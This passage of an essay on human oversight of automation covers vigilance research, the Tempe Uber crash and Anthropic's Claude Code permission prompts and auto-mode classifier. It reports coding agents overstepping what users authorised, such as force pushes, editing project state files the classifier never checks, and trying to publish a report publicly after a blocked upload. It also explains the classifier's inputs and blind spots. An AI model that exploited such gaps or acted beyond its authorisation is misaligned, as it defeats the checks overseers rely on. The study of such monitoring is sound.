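|---|---|---|
| Performance on the main task while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
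| Performance on the main task after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on a second task while the automation works | 8 | +0.29 |
| Performance on a second task after the automation fails | 3 | 0 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The first two rows show the lumberjack effect that Wickens defends, in which more automation goes with better routine performance but worse performance when the automation fails. The routine improvement is more consistent than the decline during failures. Of the nine experiments that measured takeover on the main task, five found that people did worse after more automation. The navigation experiment found one of the strongest effects, with a tau of −0.84 for both takeover and situation awareness. The workload result is weak because its test statistic of 1.28 is below the paper's critical value of 1.36.

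These numbers measure how consistently two things go together, not how much one changes the other. A tau of −1 could mean that people needed two extra seconds or that they crashed the simulator. The method also weights small and large experiments equally, and an experiment with too few participants to detect an effect is averaged in as a zero. The team acknowledged that this coarse coding might have made them underestimate the trends.

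### Between analysing and selecting

Six of the 18 experiments compared automation that only gathered or analysed information with automation that also selected an action. In these six, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The team concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once the automation selects actions for them. Where takeover is a serious concern, they recommended keeping people somewhat involved in both choosing and carrying out actions.

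The museum's agent crosses this boundary when it moves from telling the press officer "the heating is off, and 4,000 people hold tickets for Sunday" to presenting a finished email. An approval gate comes after the agent has crossed it.

The −0.90 is uncertain because only two of the six experiments measured takeover on the main task. Both were run by Manzey and Onnasch, two of the four researchers who wrote the meta-analysis, with the same colleague, Juliane Reichenbach. The two results agree and fit the explanation from active choice, but a designer should treat the boundary as a promising hypothesis. The four researchers also rejected the popular advice that a medium level of automation is best, because they found no level below which automation had benefits without drawbacks.

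### Licensed operators in a full simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning question whether any of these findings apply to skilled people in complicated workplaces. In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students. Of the other four, one used air traffic controllers, one used airline pilots, and two used military personnel, who in one case were doing tasks outside their expertise. Only the experiment with controllers scored how well participants took over, and it found no effect of automation on that or on anything else it measured.

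Jamieson and Skraaning added an experiment to these four, with licensed nuclear plant operators. The operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room, at four levels of automation of the plant's operating procedures. More automation made no consistent difference to performance or workload, but it came with better situation awareness. Tau was +1, and partial eta-squared, a measure of effect size, was 0.30, which they describe as large. Operators who have fewer steps to carry out may have more time to watch the plant, much as the students may have had more time to watch the boxes.

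This result contradicts the claim that automation reliably reduces awareness. It doesn't contradict the claim that people do worse after a failure, because Jamieson and Skraaning list no takeover score for their own experiment either. This strongly supports the later reply by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues that the study had not properly tested the lumberjack effect. The meta-analysis also found the same pattern whoever took part, which is a response to the complaint about students. But its comparison included only one takeover result from experts, so it can't show much about them.

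Neither side has therefore shown what happens when a highly automated system fails while skilled staff are doing complex work. Even so, slides from 2021 on the website of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, present the meta-analysis alongside accident reports as the evidence on automation failure.

Kaber and Endsley describe an accident that shows why experience may not protect people from losing track of an automated system. An engine on a Boeing 747 was gradually losing power over the Pacific, and the autopilot compensated with the rudder so well that the pilot did not notice, despite knowing how to fly a 747. When the autopilot failed, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Bainbridge had warned that automatic control could hide a fault in this way, and wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

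### Skill that fades over months

Most of the laboratory participants learned their task shortly before the experiment, so they had no long-practiced skill to lose. Testing Bainbridge's concern that skills decline without practice requires studying professionals before and after they get the automated aid.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors' unaided performance before and after four centres in Poland began using an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen during an examination of the bowel. The doctors still did some examinations without the system, and the study compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before it arrived with 648 from the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before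 and 22.4% after.

If the AI system caused the whole fall in detection, about one patient in seventeen left an unaided examination without a finding that the same doctors would previously have made. The design can't establish that, since the two groups were different patients and other things may have changed in the clinics. But the doctors were experienced and kept examining patients throughout, and the fall appeared within three months. Detection is also closer to an approver's work than flying an aircraft by hand is.

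### What an approver has to take over

Someone who approves emails seldom has to take over within seconds. If the museum's agent breaks down, the unsent notices sit in the queue while the press officer works out what to do. Bainbridge advised automatic shutdown for plants that can be shut down simply and cheaply. Outgoing mail, unlike an aircraft in flight, can usually be stopped that way too. The slower decisions seen in the navigation experiment would therefore do the museum little harm on most days. An agent that answers visitors' messages around the clock is a harder case, because a wrong answer about an evacuation can reach hundreds of people before anyone understands the problem.

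The failures also differ. In the takeover experiments the automation stopped, and participants knew they were on their own. The museum's agent keeps running and produces a fluent notice with the wrong day in it. Before taking over, the press officer has to notice that something is wrong, which depends on knowing enough to find the draft odd. The nearest measure in the meta-analysis is situation awareness, because the team treated following wrong advice without noticing as a sign of low awareness. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, showed no effect in four and rose in two. So the evidence that automation makes people worse at reviewing is weaker than the evidence that it makes them worse at taking over.

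Still, approvers tend to forget the knowledge they need. A press officer who used to write the notices knew that the museum never shuts on a Saturday in August, that the east entrance has separate opening hours, and that the school bookings are in another spreadsheet. Nobody wrote these facts down, because the officer came across them every week. After a year of approving drafts, the officer may have forgotten half of them, and a successor who has only ever approved drafts will never have learned them. Every notice still needs approval at that point, but the approver can check little more than the spelling.

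Part of the remedy is to give a small decision back to the person. The museum could ask the press officer to read the calendar and enter the closing day and the affected groups before seeing the draft, so that the officer can't copy the date from it. If the officer enters "Sunday" and the draft has "Saturday", the software can flag the mismatch without relying on anyone to spot it. This would take a few minutes for two public announcements a day, but with fifty booking confirmations it would become a chore that people soon do without thinking.

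Staff also need practice working without the agent. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or on a simulator where that is impossible. At the museum, the officer could get similar practice by writing one announcement a month unaided. The museum can also measure takeover much as the navigation experiment did. It could switch the agent off one morning without warning, give the officer a closure to announce, and time how long it takes to get a correct notice ready for the right list. The result is most useful if the museum can compare it with how long the same job took before it bought the agent.

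Testing *detection* needs more care. The museum could plant wrong drafts in the queue, but Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the failure rate, because operators then stop trusting the system. An officer who distrusts every draft may rewrite them all, and the museum would then pay for both the agent and the work it was supposed to save. The museum could announce that it runs such tests, keep them rare, and show the officer afterwards which drafts were planted.

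Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training the people who do. This training is easy to cut when an agent rarely fails, because there are few examples of when it was needed.

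## Watching for rare errors: the clock test and the Tempe crash

A press officer who could write a correct notice unaided may still miss a wrong date in the agent's draft, because nearly all the drafts are right. Watching for rare errors is a different task from writing, and people are often bad at it. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this kind of watching to find out how long radar operators on aircraft should stay at their screens.

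Shalev (2022) describes the experiment in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a six-inch pointer move in a circle on a plain white surface, one equal step every second. They had to report each time the pointer skipped a step, which it did 12 times in 20 minutes, or on about 1% of its moves. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break.

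After the first 30 minutes, participants missed many more skips, and their detection rate stayed low for the rest of the watch, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Participants who took a break after half an hour recovered completely.

Mackworth also tried giving participants a second task during the two-hour watch. Some had to listen for instructions by telephone, which made them worse at spotting skips overall. The only message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder, and their detection then rose sharply. Others could see a display of an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. They had orders to be especially alert in the zone and to expect more signals there, but this did not affect their detection.

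### Too little to do, or too much

One explanation for the decrement is *underload*, in which the task demands so little that attention drifts. The other is *depletion*, in which constant watching uses up a limited supply of attention. Both explain why a break helps. The effect of the telephone message is hard to explain by depletion, since encouragement shouldn't restore attention that has been used up. Underload doesn't easily account for the danger zone result, because people who were merely bored should have become more alert when given a reason to be.

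A driving experiment supports the depletion explanation. Participants spent 40 minutes in a simulated car that partly drove itself, watching for hazards that represented possible failures of the automation. They detected fewer hazards as time went on, and fewer when the researchers made the monitoring more demanding. They also reported high workload and stress, which would be unexpected if they had too little to do.

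Other driving studies have found both lower and higher mental workload when people supervise a partly automated car than during ordinary driving. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants and found no significant difference overall.

How an approval queue should be designed depends on which explanation is correct. If underload causes the decrement, the museum should give the press officer more to do with each draft, such as entering the closing date. If depletion causes it, the extra work could make the decrement worse, and the officer needs shorter sessions. Regular breaks are the safer choice because they help in either case.

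It is less clear how much the decrement matters in real work. Shalev points out that drivers, surgeons and radiologists have to stay vigilant for longer than half an hour, but this shows only that many people are exposed to the problem. The clock test is also unusually hard, because each skip lasts only a moment, while a draft stays available until someone has read it. The press officer has two announcements a day to check, which doesn't require long vigilance. The decrement is a bigger concern for someone who clears a day's queue in one sitting, or who approves a coding agent's actions for hours, since people doing the latter block fewer actions as the session goes on.

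### Why a steady machine is harder to watch

Mackworth's participants only had to watch the clock, whereas a press officer approves drafts between phone calls, after an agent has done most of the checking. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested people in a similar position. In a simple flight simulation, forty participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the gauges for faults. The participants had to catch any fault the system missed.

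*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment with this design and 24 participants. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. When the automation missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had moved off centre and press a key. For half the participants, the automation caught a constant number of faults, either 14 or 9 of the 16. For the other half, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes.

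The two groups did about equally well in the first ten minutes. After that, participants whose automation varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while the catch rate stayed low for those whose automation had constant reliability. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, and the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up.

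A shortage of faults to catch does not explain the difference, because both halves had the same number of faults on average. Within the constant half, people who had seven faults to catch every ten minutes did no better than people who had two, but this is weak evidence because each group had only six people. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues warned that complacency might still be a problem with automation that was 99% reliable, a level they had not tested.

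Their explanation draws on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of *premature cognitive commitment*. People form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and if it behaves the same way each time, they have no reason to revise that view. Automation whose reliability keeps changing gives them a reason to keep checking.

The effect also occurred only when other tasks competed for attention. When monitoring the gauges was the only task, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. The instructions in the 1992 experiment had told participants to focus on steering and fuel, so neglecting the gauges was partly a sensible response. Not every experiment finds complacency. In a simulated air traffic control task, people did not become less efficient at detecting possible conflicts between aircraft when they had help from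 a computer aid that sometimes failed.

The museum could give the press officer ten minutes, twice a day, with the phone off and nothing to do except check drafts. This would bring the work closer to the condition in which people monitored well.

### When rarity is enough

People miss rare things even when they have plenty of time to look. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, which *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* calls a dramatic rise. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*, where prevalence is the share of images that contain a target.

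The effect differs from the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's skips were equally rare at the start and the end of a watch, so rarity cannot explain why detection fell over time. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, the image in prevalence experiments stays on the screen until the viewer chooses to move on, so a momentary lapse need not cause a miss.

Tiredness doesn't explain the low-prevalence effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. In one condition they searched 250 displays, of which 10% contained a T. In the other they searched 250 such displays plus 50 extra ones, of which half contained a T for some students and all did for the rest. The second condition was a fifth longer, so tiredness should have made the students miss more Ts, but they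 found more of the Ts in the 250 regular displays than in the first condition.

Part of the cause is a change in how much evidence people want before they report a target. *Signal detection theory* separates this threshold from the ability to tell targets from other things. Let *H* be the catch rate, *F* the false alarm rate, and *z* the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. Then:

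- *Sensitivity*, or *d′*, is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*). It is higher when a person can tell good from bad more easily.
- The *criterion*, or *c*, is −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. It is higher when a person needs more evidence before objecting.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a consistent finding that rarity mainly raises the criterion and leaves sensitivity much the same. Suppose the press officer has a *d′* of 2.5. With a criterion of 0, the officer stops 89% of bad drafts and 11% of good ones. If the criterion rises to 0.75, the officer can still tell bad drafts from good ones equally well, but stops 69% of the bad ones and 2% of the good ones.

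This change can be reasonable. If 10 drafts in 1,000 are bad, an officer with the lower criterion makes about 106 mistakes, nearly all of them good drafts held up unnecessarily. An officer with the higher criterion makes about 26, but lets through about three bad drafts instead of one. The higher criterion is the worse choice if a bad draft sends thousands of people to a locked door and a false alarm wastes two minutes.

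In baggage searches with few targets, people also look directly at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. A press officer who has stopped expecting errors might likewise read the first paragraph and skip the list of recipients.

Expertise does not protect people from the effect. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe gave breast-screening specialists the same set of cancers in two settings. The specialists missed 30% in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% when cancers were common. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes an experiment in which rarity made no difference even to novices, perhaps because the task was easy. A wrong day beside an open calendar may be similarly easy to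 spot, but a false implication about a donor is harder to notice.

The frequency of each kind of error matters too. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. The players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An officer who catches a typing error every week may therefore be poorly prepared to spot a libellous sentence that appears once in two years, and a good overall catch rate would hide this.

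Feedback can strengthen the effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments with road hazards and with blood cells in which rarity made people more reluctant to report a target only when they were told after each answer whether it was right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A museum that tells its officer "no complaints" after every notice may likewise make the officer more reluctant to flag an error.

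### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

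| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and never predicts that she will enter the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Places her partly in the car's path and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
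| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Begins to steer away |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her. The system had tracked her for more than five seconds, but it discarded her previous positions each time it changed its classification, so it could not detect that she was crossing. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

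The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down toward the phone. On the previous loop of the route, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding and prevent the crash.

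Uber's decisions had left the driver as almost the only safeguard. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, gave both jobs to the driver, and used the change to put more cars on the road. The second person had also helped watch the road and keep the driver attentive.

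The Volvo that Uber modified came with automatic emergency braking, but this feature was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo expected the two systems' radars to interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own system active and its sensors working perfectly. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

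Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator could take over during that second, but no alert sounded when the delay began. If the crash was still unavoidable after the delay, the system would not brake hard to soften the impact. The design therefore relied on the operator to act in an emergency without alerting them to it. An AI agent that pauses a doubtful payment for thirty minutes and notifies nobody has the same flaw.

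Uber also had cameras pointed at its operators but seldom reviewed the footage. Its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rules. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of the operator involved in the crash, who had completed the route 73 times and received an award for performance.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. It ruled out fatigue. The crash matches Parasuraman's experiments more closely than Mackworth's, since the operator had a familiar machine to monitor and something more interesting to look at. Mackworth's participants declined after half an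 hour of watching, but the car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes, and the operator was looking away from the road.

The NTSB called the distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". A single crash cannot establish that, because people also use phones when they drive themselves. Vasta and Biondi's meta-analysis compared driving with and without partial automation, and found that drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things when it was on. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, add that automation can improve drivers' awareness of a situation if they have a reason to stay attentive.

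When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It also removed the one-second delay and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. These changes do not depend on the driver's willpower to concentrate. For outgoing mail, the equivalent of Volvo's brakes would be a separate program that compares every date in a draft with the calendar and blocks the message if any date doesn't match, and it would work as reliably on the thousandth draft as on the first.

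### Planting known errors

Such a program can't catch some errors, so the museum also needs to know how many its press officer catches. A *seeded test* measures this by inserting known errors into the normal stream of work. Many countries require one at airports, where a system called Threat Image Projection adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training.

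Seeding might also improve detection by making targets less rare. Most other remedies have had little success. Becker and colleagues list several that failed to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, and the only one that increased detection of rare targets was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. These bursts also increased false alarms.

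In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, scattering planted targets through the work helped about as much as presenting them in a burst. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition. A later experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone.

However, the planted errors have to resemble the real ones. When students searched for both Ts and Os, planting more of one letter mainly helped them find that letter. Eye tracking showed that they were looking towards shapes like the planted ones, not searching more of the display. If the museum plants only wrong dates, the officer may get better at checking dates but no better at noticing that a message is going to the wrong list. The museum could instead base its planted errors on mistakes the agent has made, and add the rare, serious kinds it most fears.

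Evidence that seeding improves detection in real jobs is much weaker than the evidence from students and letters. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases into breast screening did not improve detection over having two people examine the images. Seeding can still be worthwhile because a few test cases cost far less than a second reader, but this result is a reason not to treat the two as interchangeable.

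Another problem is how many false drafts to plant. Becker and colleagues planted one target for every five real displays, which raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%. For a museum with two public announcements a day, the same rate would mean about 146 false drafts a year, enough to cause the distrust that Bainbridge warned about. Twenty a year would be more tolerable, but would probably do little to change what the officer expects.

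Twenty planted drafts would still give a rough measurement. If the officer stopped 15 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from about 51% to 91%. The museum could tell that the officer was really checking drafts before approving them, but not whether the officer had improved since last year. It should also track the officer's false alarm rate, which may rise once the officer expects tests. The mail system has to discard any planted draft that the officer approves, or the test will send the wrong date to 4,000 people.

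## Permission prompts in Claude Code

The museum's press officer checks two announcements a day, but a developer working with a coding agent may have to approve hundreds of actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits a software project's files and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do anything from listing a folder to deleting a database. In the original design, the agent could read files freely but needed approval before it changed a file or ran a command, so nearly every step was at level 5 on the 1978 scale.

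Users approved nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93% in March 2026, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97% in August. Anthropic attributes this partly to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Many users had also set Claude Code to show fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command, and that another 43% allowed any script in a language such as Python, which in practice gives the agent almost the same freedom. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

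### What an approval rate can show

A 97% approval rate is compatible with perfect reviewing. If 3% of requests are bad, a user who refuses exactly those requests approves the other 97%. More generally, if *p* is the share of bad requests, and *H* and *F* are again the catch rate and false alarm rate, users refuse a share of *pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*. Anthropic's figure establishes only that this total is 3%.

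Suppose that one request in 500 is bad. A user who catches every bad request and refuses 2.8% of the harmless ones will approve 97% of requests, and so will a user who catches no bad requests and refuses 3% of the harmless ones. When most requests are safe, the approval rate is almost useless for estimating what share of bad requests a user catches.

The fall in refusals from 7% in March to 3% in August is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less attentive, the agent may have been making better requests, or different people may have been using it.

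Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of them. In plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a proposal, and it edits nothing until the user approves. The rejections show that users don't click "yes" to everything. But a plan is a draft of the whole job, and the option for rejecting it lets the user ask for changes and keep planning. Rejecting a plan in favor of a different design doesn't necessarily prevent any harm. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people think harder about an approach than about a single command, but it doesn't show that they catch thirteen times as many dangerous mistakes.

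People who read a proposal closely may still rely on the agent for much of their reasoning. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyse data with a coding agent. On four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments. Because both options were defensible, these choices weren't mistakes, but the specialists' agreement added little independent evidence that the agent was right.

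### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

Anthropic measured the catch rate with a seeded test, which it published in August. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of a *classifier*, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block each action. The table shows the full comparison, reconstructed from the published counts.

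| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Having a tester review everything the classifier allowed would have raised the catch rate to only 89.6%, because the testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed.

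Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This resembles the decline in Mackworth's clock test. But fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been approving commands quickly from the start.

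The testers may have been less careful than developers working on their own projects. They had no files of their own to lose and could reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment would do real damage. A developer who sees the name of their company's live database in a command has more reason to refuse it and knows more about what it could affect. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to catch than a subtle one. Even if developers on their own projects caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would stop 54% of them, still well below the classifier's 89%.

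With only one planted command per person, it is also unclear how the catch rate varies between people. Everyone might have a small chance of noticing a dangerous command, or about one tester in seven might read every prompt while the rest read none. In the second case, an organisation could improve its reviewing a lot by choosing the right reviewers. Distinguishing between these cases would require several planted commands per person.

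Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier stopped a harmless command during the same sessions, though it reports how often each stopped a dangerous one. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it built the classifier and sells the product. The same article reports that business customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. The vendor's role in recording the answers makes the finding more credible, but it would be more convincing if a group with no commercial interest replicated it.

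### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from account holders who had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database.

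Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual sessions did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on what gets flagged. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, including 63 with serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates will be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes are equally safe. The real difference could be smaller or larger than the published one.

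Users also choose modes to suit their work. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks each tool call by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more work where a level 7 accident is possible. The field data are consistent with the experiment, but they can't show that auto mode caused the lower rate of harm.

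### How auto mode sorts actions

In auto mode, the agent no longer asks the user about routine actions. The software instead puts each action through a series of checks, in this order:

1. *The user's own rules.* A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule brings up a prompt, and an "allow" rule usually lets it through. Auto mode ignores allow rules that are broad enough to let the agent run any code it likes, so most of the shortcuts that users had written for themselves stop working.
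2. *Always allowed.* Reading and searching files doesn't change anything, so these actions normally go ahead without further checks.
3. *Allowed inside the project.* The agent can edit most files in the project folder without approval. Anthropic's reason is that developers can review such edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.
4. *Checked by the classifier.* Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

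The classifier works in two stages. The first quickly decides whether to allow an action, and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons through the case before deciding. The classifier compares the action with a list of things to block, such as leaking data or bypassing review on shared systems. It then checks for exceptions and considers whether the user authorised the action.

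Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive justification could sway the decision. They don't receive the results of the agent's searches and commands either. As a result, if the agent cancels a job called "abc123" that the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the name or invented it.

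When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and the user decided what to do next.

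This kind of check would do little to catch the wrong closing day in the museum's notice. The manager wanted a notice, the ticket holders were the right recipients, and the message contained nothing confidential. A classifier that looks for dangerous or unauthorised actions is unlikely to stop an authorised message that contains a factual error.

The rule for project files also has a gap. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately vague requests, such as cancelling "my stale job" for a particular ticket number. When the usual command wasn't available, the agent often directly edited files in the project folder that recorded the state of jobs and stored data, and the classifier never checked those edits. They made up 51 of the 115 out-of-scope actions that went through.

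Being inside the project folder is only a rough guide to whether an action is reversible. Editing a draft in a shared folder at the museum is harmless, unless another program emails whatever appears in that folder.

### Errors and the limits of consent

In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The table shows how the second stage changed the results.

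| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage nearly eliminated false alarms but let through more of the dangerous actions. The full system is better at telling safe actions from dangerous ones (*d′* rose from about 2.9 to 3.6), but it needs more evidence before it blocks an action (the criterion rose from about −0.1 to 0.8).

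The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases. If the classifier missed nine of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had authorised. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might do a *force push*, which overwrites the project's shared history. The request is related to the force push but doesn't clearly authorise it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no fix that did more good than harm.

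According to Anthropic's current documentation, to clear a block in conversation the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force push will overwrite. Saying "You can force-push" is not enough. Each approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing permission. By the same standard, a museum manager who types "let people know about Sunday" has not clearly authorised an email to 4,000 people, let alone a message to the press list.

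The classifier does much worse when requests are vague. In the test by Ji and colleagues, 81% of out-of-scope actions went ahead. Even among actions that reached the classifier, it allowed 70% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 32% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these figures with Anthropic's 17%, because their test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together.

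*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of Claude Code and two other coding agents, Codex and Qwen Code, on the same requests. Claude Code's classifier blocked 11 of 24 out-of-scope actions (46%) and 19 of 52 authorised ones (37%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The classifier often lacked the information needed to give the right answer. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files without saying that colleagues' files were off limits.

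Yang and colleagues then added a statement of scope to each request, such as a limit to files in the development environment that belonged to a particular person and component. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's classifier missed 8% of out-of-scope actions, down from 67%, and its false alarm rate fell from 42% to 2%. The 67% comes from a repeat run of the original requests, in which the classifier missed 16 of the 24 actions instead of 13. When the three agents redid the full tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

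The added statements were complete and correct because they came from the test's answer key, but real users will leave things out. Still, the results suggest that a sentence written before the work starts can help more than a stronger classifier, since Yang and colleagues found that stronger models did not reliably catch more. The museum could tell its agent to send closure notices only to people with tickets for the closed day and to schools with a booking.

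The results also suggest that human approvers can contribute knowledge the agent may lack, because users know whose files they meant even if they never said so. A prompt lets them apply that knowledge only if it shows whose files the agent is about to delete.

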